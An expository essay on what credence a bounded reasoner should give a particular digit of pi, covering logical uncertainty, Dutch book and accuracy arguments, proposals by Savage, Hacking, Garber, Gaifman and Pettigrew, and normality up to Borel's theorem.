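# Digits of pi, normality, and what a bounded reasoner should believe about them

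## The question and the ideas it rests on

The number π is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. Its decimal expansion begins 3.14159 and continues forever without settling into a repeating pattern, so it has a millionth digit after the decimal point and even a googolth, where a googol is 10^100. Nobody knows what the googolth digit is. What credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1, should someone have that it is a 7?

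Most people, if pressed, say one tenth. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, put nearly the same question to readers of a mathematics blog and assigned a probability of about one tenth to each of the ten possible digits. Yuan then pointed out that this answer is strange, because it looks like a claim that the digits of π are evenly distributed, which no one has proved. (The conjecture that π is "normal" says that they are, in a strong sense.) Even if someone proved it, the googolth digit would not be random. It is one particular digit, so "it is a 7" is either true or false, just as "91 is prime" is.

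One rival answer is that the credence should be 0 or 1. The definition of π settles the digit, so the claim that it is a 7 either follows from arithmetic or contradicts it, and the standard axioms of probability give every logical truth probability 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to a nearer digit, the 87,653rd. If that digit is a 7, a reasoner who fully obeys the axioms must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person would find this advice hard to use, because they would have to guess which of the two values applies.

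Garrabrant and colleagues propose that someone who knows nothing bearing directly on a mathematical claim should fall back on the rate at which similar claims turn out true. This supports a probability of one tenth that the googolth digit of π is a 9, and they would distrust anyone who felt almost sure of it for no reason. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of reliable AI, gave the same figure of roughly 10% in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, for a reasoner who has observed, but not proved, that the digits of π tend to be uniformly distributed.

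One could also refuse to give a number. No chance process produced the digit, no theorem fixes how often 7s appear in π in the long run, and there is only one googolth position, so nobody can repeat the trial. For these reasons, someone might think that "I don't know" is the complete answer and that one tenth is falsely precise. But they would still have to make decisions that depend on the digit. If offered a ticket that pays ten dollars if the digit is a 7, they would have to decide whether to pay fifty cents for it, or three dollars.

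### Digits, frequencies and the work of computing

A decimal expansion is a sum of tenths, hundredths, thousandths and so on, so π is 3 + 1/10 + 4/100 + 1/1000 + .... The nth digit after the decimal point is the last digit of the whole-number part of π × 10^n. For n = 2, π × 10^n is 314.159..., its whole-number part is 314, and the last digit of that is 4. The same rule gives the googolth digit, except that the whole number has a googol and one digits.

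Base 10 is a convention, and π can also be written in base 16, called hexadecimal. The hexadecimal expansion uses powers of 16 and needs sixteen symbols, the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, which stand for the values 10 to 15. In this notation π begins 3.243f, which means 3 + 2/16 + 4/256 + 3/4096 + 15/65536. Because the two expansions have different digits, a fact about the hexadecimal digits may not hold for the decimal ones.

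The digit 7 appears 0 times among the first ten decimal digits of π, 4 times among the first fifty and 8 times among the first hundred. In the largest published computation, by the hardware-testing outlet StorageReview, it appears 31,399,999,501,058 times among the first 314 trillion (*Benchmark Validation File*, 2025). As proportions, these counts are 0, 0.08, 0.08 and about 0.0999999984. If the proportion approaches a single value as the number of digits grows without end, that value is the limiting frequency of 7. No finite count can establish the limiting frequency. If the 7s stopped for good after the quadrillionth place, that frequency would be 0 and all these counts would still be correct.

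π is a computable number: there is a finite set of instructions that, for any n, delivers the nth digit after finitely many steps. The definition puts no cap on how many steps, and that is where the trouble lies. The fraction 1/7 makes a useful comparison. Its expansion repeats the block 142857, so its googolth digit depends only on the remainder when 10^100 is divided by 6. That remainder is 4, the fourth digit of the block is 8, and the googolth digit of 1/7 is therefore 8. Long division of a googol by 6 takes about a hundred small steps, because a googol has 101 digits. The work grows with the length of n when written down, and hardly anyone would notice the difference between the millionth digit and the googolth.

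Every known method of finding the nth digit of π takes a number of steps at least roughly proportional to n, even the digit-extraction formulas, which reach a distant digit without computing all the earlier ones. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, about the pace of a leading supercomputer, would need 10^82 seconds to perform a googol steps. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Nobody has found a shortcut like the one for 1/7 or proved that none exists. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give their 10% on the assumption that there is no efficient way to guess the distant digits.

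### Believing things about settled facts

A person's credences affect how they act. A commuter with credence 0.3 that the train will be late may leave early on the day of a job interview but not on other days. In betting terms, having credence 0.1 that a particular digit of pi is a 7 means treating one dollar as the fair price for a ticket that pays ten dollars if the digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise.

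A bounded reasoner has limited time and memory, as every person and every computer does. A chess player with two minutes left on the clock is one example. The rules and the position already determine whether a move wins against best play, but she cannot follow every line to the end, so she has to decide whether to play it without being certain.

She has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement that logic and arithmetic already settle but that the reasoner has not worked out. A shopper who wonders whether the thirty prices on a list add up to more than a hundred dollars has it too, since the list contains everything needed for the answer. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe the general case as a reasoner who knows a program and the language it is written in, but not what the program outputs. A short program for the digits of π fits this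 description well.

We test calibration over many credences at once. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. We can check credences about the digits of π in a similar way, with hindsight. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) recounts that in 1853 the English schoolmaster William Shanks sent the printer a value of π to 607 decimal places, more than anyone had written out before. Suppose a reader of his book had given credence one tenth to "this digit is a 7" at every later position. That reader would have been well calibrated over the positions computers have since calculated, where the proportion of 7s differs from one tenth by less than two parts in a billion.

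That is a good score, but calibration is a weaker test than it looks. Someone who had the full list of digits, and gave credence 1 to every true claim about them and 0 to every false one, would also be perfectly calibrated. Calibration therefore can't settle whether to use one tenth or the extreme values, since reasoners who know different things can be well calibrated with either. The test also can't be applied to the googolth digit, because no one will ever be able to check a claim about it with present methods.

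That digit has only one possible value, which a person could work out by thought alone given enough time, whereas an unrolled die has six possible results and someone has to roll it to find out which comes up. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer whose program is known. A person may be unsure of its output because the input came from a coin toss she did not see, which they call empirical uncertainty, or because she has not had time to work out what the program does, which they call logical uncertainty. Most practical cases mix the two.

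A die that has landed under a cup is already fixed, just as the googolth digit of pi is, and few people object to giving each face a probability of one sixth before lifting the cup. The digit differs from the die mainly in its alternatives. A person can fully describe a world in which the die shows a 2 instead of a 5 without contradiction, but nine of the ten candidate values for the digit contradict arithmetic that the reasoner accepts. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, make this point about whether the googolth digit is odd. They say one half is the intuitive answer, but it is hard to imagine a world in which mathematical facts are different.

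*What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, an essay that takes up the LessWrong example, finds no significant difference between this case and ordinary uncertainty. The two do feel alike, since in both a person has to act without a piece of information. But standard probability theory lets the person with the cup spread her belief over six consistent possibilities, while the person with the digit wants to spread hers over ten, nine of which are impossible. Anyone who treats the two cases alike still has to explain which rule of the standard theory to give up.

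### Published, affordable and out of reach

How much any of this matters depends on the digit's position. StorageReview computed 314 trillion digits on a single server from July to November 2025, and Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) confirms this as the record. The digits can be downloaded publicly in 628 files, which Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, describe as the largest collection available. For positions up to 314 trillion, then, it makes sense to look the digit up. The trillionth digit is a 2, and a reader who has checked should have a credence close to 0 that it is a 7. The credence should not be exactly 0, because readers and publishers make mistakes. For example, the headline of the Guinness announcement gives 340 trillion where the text gives 314 trillion.

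A digit of pi can be published and still be unknown to a particular person. Garrabrant and colleagues picked the 87,653rd digit as an example of one they didn't know themselves, although computers passed that position long ago. Someone who has to answer on the spot may know no more about that digit than about the googolth, but the 87,653rd is much easier to find.

Some digits of pi are unpublished but could be computed with resources we can estimate. The quadrillionth digit, at position 10^15, is about 3.2 times as far out as the record. StorageReview reports that its record run took 110 days and 4,305 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 13.70 kilowatt-hours per trillion digits, and that disk use peaked at 1.43 pebibytes (a pebibyte is a little over a thousand terabytes). In proportion, reaching the quadrillionth digit would take roughly 350 days, 13,700 kilowatt-hours and 4.6 pebibytes. The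 actual requirements would be somewhat higher, since the work grows a little faster than the number of digits. They also depend heavily on the equipment. The previous record, of 300 trillion digits, used an estimated 33,600 kilowatt-hours on a cluster of machines. A credence about a digit in this range is provisional, since a person can assign a probability of one tenth to a value today and check that forecast against the next record.

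We can't compute the googolth digit of π. The methods used in record-setting computations would have to produce all the digits before it, and even at one digit per atom, storing them would require about 10^20 times as many atoms as the observable universe contains, on the usual estimate of 10^80. No improvement in disks or processors could overcome that. Computing the digit would require a new mathematical idea, a shortcut like the one for 1/7, where the remainder when n is divided by 6 determines the nth digit. Until someone finds one, we can judge a credence about this digit only by its justification.

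### Two different claims

"π is normal" and "the googolth digit of π is 7 with probability one tenth" are claims about different things, so the first need not be the justification for the second. Normality is a property of the infinite sequence of digits, and no single digit affects it. If the googolth digit of π were replaced with any other, the new number would be normal exactly when π is. The probability claim is about what a reasoner with certain information should believe about one digit.

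A claim about how often a digit appears and a credence about one particular digit can each be right without the other. In 1/7 the digit 7 has a limiting frequency of one sixth, yet anyone who has done the division gives "its googolth digit is 7" a credence of 0. The 7s in π might thin out and vanish somewhere past the 10^1000th place, so that π is not normal, and one tenth could still be the right credence for someone asked today about the googolth digit. Yuan mentions a case where mathematicians do base a credence on a frequency. Before any divisibility tests, they give a large number N a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, which is 1 in 230 for numbers near a googol. The prime number theorem establishes that frequency, but moving from the theorem to a belief about one particular number takes a further step. For π, the frequency has not been proved either. Even a proof of normality would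 not by itself make one tenth the right credence, and anyone who holds that credence now needs an argument that does not depend on normality.

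## Must the credence be 0 or 1?

The argument that a rational credence about a digit of π has to be 0 or 1 rests on four premises:

1. Rational credences obey the axioms of probability.
2. If credences obey the axioms and give certain statements credence 1, they also give credence 1 to everything that follows from those statements.
3. The reasoner has credence 1 in the axioms of arithmetic and in a definition of π.
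4. The axioms and the definition together either prove or refute "the nth digit of π is d".

If they prove the statement, her credence in it must be 1, and if they refute it, 0.

Premise 2 follows from the axioms of probability. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) includes among its axioms for sentences the condition that a sentence is never more probable than anything it entails. So if the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1 and entail that the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" also has probability 1, however long the proof is.

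Premise 4 needs care because Gödel showed in 1931 that the usual axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, leave some arithmetical sentences neither provable nor refutable. Claims about single digits of π are not among these sentences, because π is computable and anyone with enough paper could write out the computation of a digit as a proof. Someone might also doubt premise 3 because they are slightly unsure of arithmetic itself, but that doubt would not justify a credence of one tenth. A reasoner with credence 0.999 in the axioms would still need a credence of at least 0.999 in every digit claim the axioms prove.

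Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, names two arguments as the best support for the remaining premise, premise 1. According to the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, credences are irrational if they commit a person to a series of bets that together lose money whatever happens. According to James Joyce's 1998 accuracy argument, credences are irrational if some alternative set is closer to the truth whatever happens. Both arguments depend on which possibilities "whatever happens" covers.

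### Ten tickets at ten cents

Suppose there are ten tickets on the trillionth digit of π, one for each value from 0 to 9. The ticket with the right value pays $1 and the others pay nothing. A reasoner who has not looked up the digit will buy or sell any ticket at 10 cents.

Her prices are consistent because the full set of tickets costs $1 and pays $1. If she valued each ticket at 12 cents, a bookmaker could sell her the set for $1.20 and pay back $1. If she valued each at 8 cents, he could buy the set from her for 80 cents and collect $1. She would lose 20 cents in both cases, and he would not need to know anything about π. Her price for a combination of digits must also equal the sum of her prices for those digits. If she paid 55 cents for a ticket on "the digit is odd", he could sell her that ticket and buy the five odd-numbered tickets from her for 50 cents. The payouts would cancel and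 he would keep 5 cents.

A second bookmaker has looked up the digit, which is a 2. He buys the 2-ticket from her for 10 cents and sells her the other nine for a total of 90 cents. She pays him $1 on the ticket she sold and collects nothing on the nine she bought, so she loses $1.80 overall. He can repeat this at every later position whose digit he has on record.

On the usual definition, which Garber (1983) gives in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, credences are incoherent if they license a series of bets that loses in every possible state of the world. If possible states must be logically consistent, the trillionth digit is a 2 in all of them, and she loses in all of them. She can avoid a sure loss only by pricing the 2-ticket at $1 and the rest at $0. The accuracy argument favors the same credences. Measured by squared distance from the truth, where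 0 is perfect, her ten credences score 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90, while a credence of 1 in the digit 2 and 0 in the others scores 0 in every consistent state.

But the same thing could happen with the die under the cup. A bookmaker who had peeked could take about $1.67 from someone who priced each face at a sixth of a dollar. We would call that bettor less informed than the bookmaker, not irrational. A defender of the argument can answer that only the die has other logically consistent outcomes, so our reasoner would lose the bets on the digit even if the bookmaker had chosen them by luck.

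That is correct, but she has no way to act on it. There are ten packages of bets like the one he offered, one for each possible digit. Each package loses her $1.80 if its digit is the right one and earns her 20 cents otherwise. By her credences, its expected value is 0.1 × (−1.80) + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0. She can know that exactly one of the ten is certain to lose and still have no idea which. If she suspects that the bookmaker has looked up the digit, she should refuse to trade, but that is advice about choosing opponents, and it applies equally to bets on dice.

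A loss might count against her only if somebody could find the bets that cause it. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) discusses models of arbitrage (risk-free profit from someone's prices) in which the traders have limited computing power. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues apply a similar restriction. No bookmaker can find the losing bets for the googolth digit with present methods, so a price of 10 cents would be safe there. But an unrestricted version of this idea awkwardly implies that a price of 10 cents on the quadrillionth digit would stop being rational on the day a stranger computed it, even if the person who set the price had learned nothing.

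### Which possibilities count

The statistician Leonard Savage, who had given the theory of personal probability its best-known axioms, raised this problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). His example was a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage thought that some departures from the theory were unavoidable and that a few, such as not computing the digit in this case, were praiseworthy. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it. One source of trouble is that deciding how long to think also takes thought.

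So Savage keeps the theory as a rule but permits the ten-cent prices as a sensible departure from it. He gives up the claim that a person should always follow the theory. The weakness of this position is that it doesn't explain which departures are sensible. Someone who prices all ten tickets at 50 cents also departs from the theory, and she will lose $4 to the first bookmaker who sells her the set. Savage would surely have wanted to treat her prices differently from the ten-cent ones.

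Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), which follows Savage's paper in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*, makes what is possible for a person depend on what she knows. She may know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing all their consequences. A sure loss is then a loss in every state that is possible for her. Pettigrew develops this into a general norm. A world is "personally possible" for someone at a given time if nothing she has experienced or thought through has ruled it out. Some personally possible worlds are logically impossible, such as one where the trillionth digit of π is a 5.

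A theorem of de Finetti's makes this effect precise. Each possible world assigns a list of truth values to a set of statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A person's credences in those statements avoid a sure loss over those worlds exactly when they are a weighted average of the lists.

| Worlds the reasoner has not ruled out | Prices that avoid a sure loss | Are ten prices of 10 cents allowed? |
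|---|---|---|
| Only those with the true digit | $1 for the true digit, nothing for the rest | No |
| Those in which exactly one of the ten claims is true | Any ten prices, none negative, that add up to $1 | Yes |
| All 1,024 combinations of true and false | Any ten prices from nothing to $1 | Yes |

The middle row describes most people who think about the googolth digit. It allows a price of 10 cents for every ticket, and it equally allows 91 cents for the ticket on 7 and 1 cent for each of the others. Hacking's change removes the objection to a credence of one tenth but gives no reason to choose that credence.

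The approach looks too permissive in the last row. Pettigrew works through a small case that carries over to digits. In the digit version, the statements are "it is a 3", "it is a 7" and "it is a 3 or a 7". Someone who has not noticed how they are related has eight personally possible worlds and may hold any three credences, including a lower one for "a 3 or a 7" than for "a 7". Once she sees that the third statement is the other two joined by "or", four worlds remain. Her credence in it must then be at least as high as in either part and no higher than the sum of her credences in the parts. Once she also sees that the digit can't be both, three worlds remain and her credence in the third statement must equal that sum.

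Sinan Dogramaci has objected that a norm like this is empty, since for any statement, there could be somebody who can't rule out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that there may be no statement that everyone has to be certain of, but it doesn't follow that there is someone who need not be certain of anything. A logic teacher who has derived a formula many times has ruled out the worlds where it fails, so she breaks the norm if her credence in it is 0.5.

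The reply answers the charge that the norm is empty, but another complaint remains, which is that the norm requires less of people the less they think. A person who never considers whether the digits exclude one another may price every ticket at 50 cents without violating it. Pettigrew would criticise her for her ignorance if she could have removed it with little effort. This criticism rests on a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that information obtained without using any resources never lowers the expected value of a decision. A reasoner who could compute anything without using resources would therefore have to be logically omniscient, while any other reasoner would have to do a computation only if it was worth the resources it used.

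Garber's version changes the language instead of the list of worlds. A Bayesian treats rational beliefs as credences that obey the probability axioms. Garber distinguishes a "global" Bayesian, who wants a robot that can express everything in science and reason about all of it, from a "local" one, who wants something like a pocket calculator for one problem at a time. The local Bayesian enters only the sentences that matter to the problem and treats each as a unit with no internal structure, even a sentence like "arithmetic entails that the digit is a 7". This leaves out the meaning of "entails", so a state in which the sentence is false counts as possible, and the sentence can have any credence between 0 and 1.

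To keep the word "entails" from being an idle label, Garber adds one condition. If A ⊢ B is the sentence "A entails B", then

P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B).

The condition assigns probability 0 to A being true and entailing B while B is false. Let A be the axioms of arithmetic with a definition of π and B be "the digit is a 7", and suppose the reasoner is certain of A. Her credence in B must then be at least as high as her credence that A entails B. If she is also certain that exactly one digit is correct and that arithmetic entails exactly one, her credences in the ten digits must match her credences in the ten entailments, so 0.1 for each entailment gives 0.1 for each digit. Garber proved that, apart from one trivial kind of case, the condition can hold while every entailment sentence has a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

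Garber also wanted to explain how evidence already known can support a new theory. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravitation with an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Because the anomaly was already certain, conditioning on it could not raise anyone's confidence in the theory. Garber held that confidence rose because of the discovery that the theory entailed the anomaly, which a logically omniscient scientist could never have made. He also thought it absurd that Bayesian theory should treat ignorance of the smallest prime above a million (it is 1,000,003) as irrational and ignorance of the number of books in the Library of Congress as excusable. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's cannot solve the Einstein problem and that a standard Bayesian solution exists. If so, Garber has one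 less reason for his approach, but his treatment of the digit does not depend on that reason.

A more damaging objection is that Garber still requires omniscience about truth-functional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A computer calculates the trillionth digit by changing a finite number of on-off switches according to fixed rules. If the language has a sentence for the state of each switch at each step, those three words are enough to state the rules and the starting state, which together entail the digit. A reasoner who is certain of both must then be certain of the digit. Garber can avoid this only by leaving such sentences out of the language. His local approach allows that, but the reasoner's credence of one tenth then depends on which sentences she leaves out.

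In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman builds his theory around that restriction. He requires credences to fit together only across a limited set of sentences, and only with respect to inferences the reasoner can carry out within that set. For our reasoner, the set might contain the ten digit claims and simple combinations such as "the digit is odd". No derivation within the set leads from arithmetic to a particular digit, so the reasoner may assign 0.1 to each claim. For the second decimal of π, the derivation is short enough for the reasoner to carry out, so the claim that the digit is 4 must have credence 1.

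On Gaifman's account, a reasoner's probabilities are relative to a stock of sentences, so the probability of a statement may change when a new question adds sentences to the stock. This leaves unclear which conclusions are within her reach. Each step in computing a digit is an easy inference she can make, but it is hard to say at which step the chain becomes too long for her. A bookmaker who led her through the chain one step at a time, offering a bet at each step, could exploit the changes in her probabilities. Where the limit lies matters a good deal for the hundredth digit, but hardly at all for the googolth, because that chain is too long for anything in the universe to complete.

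Another strategy, associated with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, keeps only logically possible worlds. It holds that people who seem ignorant of mathematics are really ignorant about words. Everyone knows the one necessary truth, but our reasoner doesn't know that the sentence "the trillionth digit of π is a 2" expresses it. This is ordinary empirical uncertainty, since words could have meant something else. The problem is that she does know what "digit", "trillionth" and "π" mean, and those facts settle what the sentence expresses. The strategy therefore adds that minds are divided into fragments, so a person can know each fact without putting them together. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that the strategy fails even with this addition.

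### Learning by computing

The accounts so far are mainly about credences at one moment. A digit of π also raises a question about how credences change, since a reasoner's credence can go from 0.1 to nearly 1 without new information from the outside world.

Bayesians usually describe learning as conditioning. A person who learns E replaces her credence in H with her earlier credence in H given E, which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). If she is logically omniscient, this can't describe learning a digit of pi by computing it, because her credence was already 1 in the true digit and 0 in every other, and conditioning leaves those credences unchanged.

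For a reasoner who starts at 0.1, conditioning works in one kind of case. Suppose she runs a program that prints the right digit 99.9% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine. It prints a 2. Her new credence in the 2 is

(0.1 × 0.999) / (0.1 × 0.999 + 0.9 × 0.001/9) = 0.999.

She has treated the printout like a thermometer reading. That fairly describes someone who looks a digit up or trusts StorageReview's files.

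Conditioning is a poor description of what a person or machine does when computing. The googolth digit of 1/7 depends only on the remainder when 10^100 is divided by 6. Suppose someone who has not noticed that the expansion repeats learns that the remainder is 4 and conditions on it. Her credences about the digit don't change, because she never thought the remainder had anything to do with it. To work out that the digit is 8, she has to see that long division by 7 repeats after six steps, and she may have had no credence about that beforehand. Conditioning can only use connections that are already in her credences, and most of computing consists of finding new ones. A record computation of π also passes through intermediate numbers trillions of digits long, and a bounded reasoner doesn't have enough memory to hold credences about all their possible values in advance.

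Pettigrew allows for this by distinguishing two ways of learning. If a person finds out that a statement she already had a credence in is true, as when a tutor tells her so, she should condition on it. But she may instead rule out some worlds directly, as the person who notices the repetition in 1/7 does, even though no statement she had a credence in picks out exactly those worlds. In this second case, several of the standard arguments for conditioning fail because they need an expected value for each plan of revision, and her old credences are not enough to determine those values. Pettigrew holds that David Lewis's argument from bets placed before and after learning still works, as does an argument about accuracy that Pettigrew and Ray Briggs published in 2018.

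In papers of the 1960s and 1970s, Good wrote of "evolving" probabilities, and later of "dynamic" ones, which change through thinking alone. His main example was chess, where a player revises her estimate of a position as she analyses it, though the board stays the same. Good also distinguished the rationality of maximising expected gain from that of maximising it after a deduction for the time and effort of thinking, and he recommended the latter. On this view, a reasoner can properly assign probability 0.1 to a particular value of the trillionth digit before computing it, and should move to a figure close to 0 or 1 afterwards.

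In return, full coherence becomes a goal rather than a test that credences must pass today. Garber objects that a model of this kind gives too little guidance. Suppose the reasoner proves that the digit is odd. She must raise her credence in "odd" to 1 and adjust the others to fit. She could put 0.2 on each odd digit, or 0.96 on the 7 and 0.01 on each other odd digit, and nothing in the model favors either choice. Conditioning would have given 0.2. Garber also dislikes having one procedure for facts and another for theorems, and he points out that the model cannot help with Einstein's case, because the anomaly was already certain, so making it certain given the theory changes no credence. For someone interested in π, the lack of guidance is the most serious of these objections, because any account that lets probabilities change during a computation ought to rule out some of the changes.

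### Degrees of incoherence

One could also accept that 10 cents a ticket is incoherent and ask how incoherent it is. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane do this in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012) and again in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019). They start from Savage's challenge to explain how someone can represent her uncertainty so that she can learn just by thinking or computing. In de Finetti's betting game, the only coherent price for a mathematical constant is its value. The trillionth digit is 2, so a ticket that pays that many dollars is worth $2, but our reasoner, who averages the digits 0 to 9, will offer $4.50.

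They examine two solutions before proposing their own. One is to relax the rule that a person who has probabilities for some statements must have them for all their logical combinations, which is roughly what Hacking, Garber and Gaifman do. The other comes from Good, who imagined a "statistician's stooge", an assistant who sees everything and passes on only part of it. Suppose an assistant looks up the 87,653rd digit of π and writes it on a card. The reasoner can coherently give each possible digit on the card a credence of 0.1, provided she sets aside her knowledge of where the digit came from. But Bayesians normally insist that a person use all her evidence, and she would be ignoring the one fact that determines the digit.

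Their own proposal uses a rate of incoherence, which is the guaranteed loss divided by some measure of the size of the bets. The division is needed because anyone could double the loss by doubling the stakes. On this proposal, a person can give a digit a credence of 0.1 and reason from it, even though her credences are still incoherent. She can ask whether setting a further price would make her position worse, and she can watch the rate fall as she computes.

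Applying the index directly to the ten tickets causes problems, however. If we measure the loss per dollar of ticket value and count only worlds with the true digit, our reasoner's worst bet is selling the winning ticket at 10 cents, which loses 90 cents on the dollar. Someone who prices every ticket at 50 cents never loses more than 50 cents on the dollar, so she counts as less incoherent, even though anyone could make a certain profit by selling her all ten tickets. Dividing instead by the amount each person puts at risk is no better, because every price strictly between nothing and $1 then has the same rate of 1. We can repair the ranking by counting a world for each of the ten digits, which gives the 10-cent prices a rate of 0. But that repair comes from Hacking's choice of possibilities again, not from the index.

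Daoust discusses a related defence of the Bayesian ideal, that it matters because people can come closer to it or stay further away. Someone with a hunch that the googolth digit is 7 might put 0.5 on 7 and divide the rest equally among the other digits. Their squared distance from the truth is then about 0.28 if the digit is 7 and about 1.17 if it is not. A reasoner who puts 0.1 on each digit has a squared distance of 0.90 in every case. Which of them is nearer to the ideal depends on a digit that no one can compute, so neither can use nearness as a guide.

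Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* (2022), complain that some proposals merely replace logical omniscience with a different logical idealisation, while others leave the reasoner with no logical competence. Both complaints apply to cases above. Garber's calculator must recognise every truth-functional tautology, and the person in the last row of the table need not notice that a digit can't be both a 3 and a 7. Skipper and Bjerring want the theory to describe what a reasoner can infer with limited resources, and to require her credences to respect that much logic. This seems the right demand. For π, it would distinguish someone who hasn't seen that ten tickets pay out $1 between them from someone who hasn't computed a trillion digits. It still faces Gaifman's difficulty about where to draw the line, though a theory that measures resources in steps at least provides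 a unit for specifying the limit.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that much of this literature has addressed the central problem. He considers a chess player who needs someone to explain that her opponent can mate her. She already knew every fact in the explanation, including where the bishop could go, but had not put them together in a form she could act on. Schwarz thinks that understanding such failures requires a model of how people store and retrieve information, and that many authors only describe the resulting beliefs formally. Someone who has memorised a formula for π is in a similar position with the hundredth digit, since she has all the information and could work out the digit in an afternoon. But she has no way to compute the googolth digit from the formula, so better retrieval would not help her find it.

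## What normality means and what has been proved

Someone who can't compute the googolth digit of π might try to base her credence on how often each digit appears in the whole infinite expansion. She would know these frequencies if she knew that π was normal. A number is simply normal in base b if each of the b digits has limiting frequency 1/b. It is normal in base b if every block of k digits has limiting frequency 1/b^k, for every k. In a number that is normal in base 10, the block 77 starts at one position in a hundred and the block 314159 at one in a million. A number is absolutely normal if it is normal in every whole-number base from 2 up.

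The number 0.01234567890123456789..., which repeats the digits 0 to 9 in order forever, is simply normal in base 10. It is not normal, because only ten of the hundred two-digit blocks ever occur (01, 12, 23 and so on, up to 90), each with frequency one tenth instead of one hundredth. No rational number is normal in any base, because its digits eventually repeat with some period L. From then on, at most L different blocks of any given length occur, but normality in base b requires all b^k blocks of length k, and b^k exceeds L when k is large enough.

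Some failures of normality are harder to spot, because counting single digits never reveals them. In *Abelian-normal decimal expansions*, Campbell (2026) starts with an expansion whose two-digit groups are evenly distributed, then rewrites every group 10 as 01, every 21 as 12 and every 02 as 20. Reversing a pair keeps the same digits, so each digit still has frequency 1/10. But the block 01 now has frequency 3/200 instead of the 1/100 that normality requires, because it makes up 2/100 of the groups and 1/100 of the equally numerous blocks that straddle two groups.

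Normality also depends on the base. A number is normal in base 2 exactly when it is normal in base 16, because each hexadecimal digit represents a block of four binary digits. This argument doesn't extend to bases 2 and 10, because no positive power of 2 is also a power of 10. Work by J. W. S. Cassels and Wolfgang Schmidt in 1959 and 1960 implies that some numbers are normal in one of these bases and not in the other. So a proof that π is normal in base 2 would not by itself show that π is normal in base 10. Bailey and Crandall's Hypothesis A, which is unproved, would imply only that π is normal in base 2.

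Many proofs use an equivalent definition of normality. Moving the decimal point of π two places to the right and dropping the whole-number part leaves the remainder 0.15926.... Other shifts leave other remainders. If a remainder lies between 0.7 and 0.8, the next digit of π is 7, and if it lies between 0.77 and 0.78, the next two digits are 77. A number is normal in base 10 exactly when its remainders for shifts of 0, 1, 2, 3, ... places spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, so that each subinterval gets a share of them equal to its length.

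### Borel's theorem

Émile Borel introduced normal numbers in 1909 and proved that almost every real number is absolutely normal. Here "almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so intervals with an arbitrarily small total length can cover them all. A number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is therefore absolutely normal with probability 1.

The proof uses the law of large numbers. The decimal digits of a number picked in this way behave like independent rolls of a fair ten-sided die. Among the first N digits, the expected number of 7s is N/10 and the variance is 0.09N. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the share of 7s differs from one tenth by more than some small ε is at most 0.09/(ε²N). This bound shrinks as N grows, but too slowly to complete the proof, because its sum over all N is infinite.

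A standard way around this is to check the share only when N is a perfect square. *On Normality Preserving Operations* (Manai, 2026) uses this method in a more general setting. The bounds 0.09/(ε²j²) for N = j² have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a series of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. So, with probability 1, the share of 7s is within ε of one tenth at all but finitely many squares. Only about 2j digits are added between one square and the next, too few compared with j² to change the share much. Since this works for ε = 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on, the share converges to one tenth with probability 1.

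The same argument works for any digit in any base. It also works for blocks of k digits. Overlapping blocks are not independent, so we sort the starting positions into k classes, such that blocks in the same class never overlap, and apply the argument to each class separately. For each base and block, the exceptions form a set of measure zero, and there are only countably many such sets. We can therefore list them and cover the first with intervals of total length δ/2, the second with δ/4, the third with δ/8, and so on. The total length is at most δ, which can be as small as we like, so the set of numbers that fail for at least one base and block also has measure zero.

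None of this shows whether π is normal. A set that contains only π has measure zero, so π could be one of the exceptions. These include all fractions and uncountably many irrational numbers, such as the irrationals whose decimal expansions never contain a 1. We can't assume that π has every property that almost all real numbers have, because it already lacks one of them. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, since there are only countably many finite sets of instructions for computing them, but π is computable, as are e and √2. Borel's theorem does not rule out that every computable number fails to be normal.

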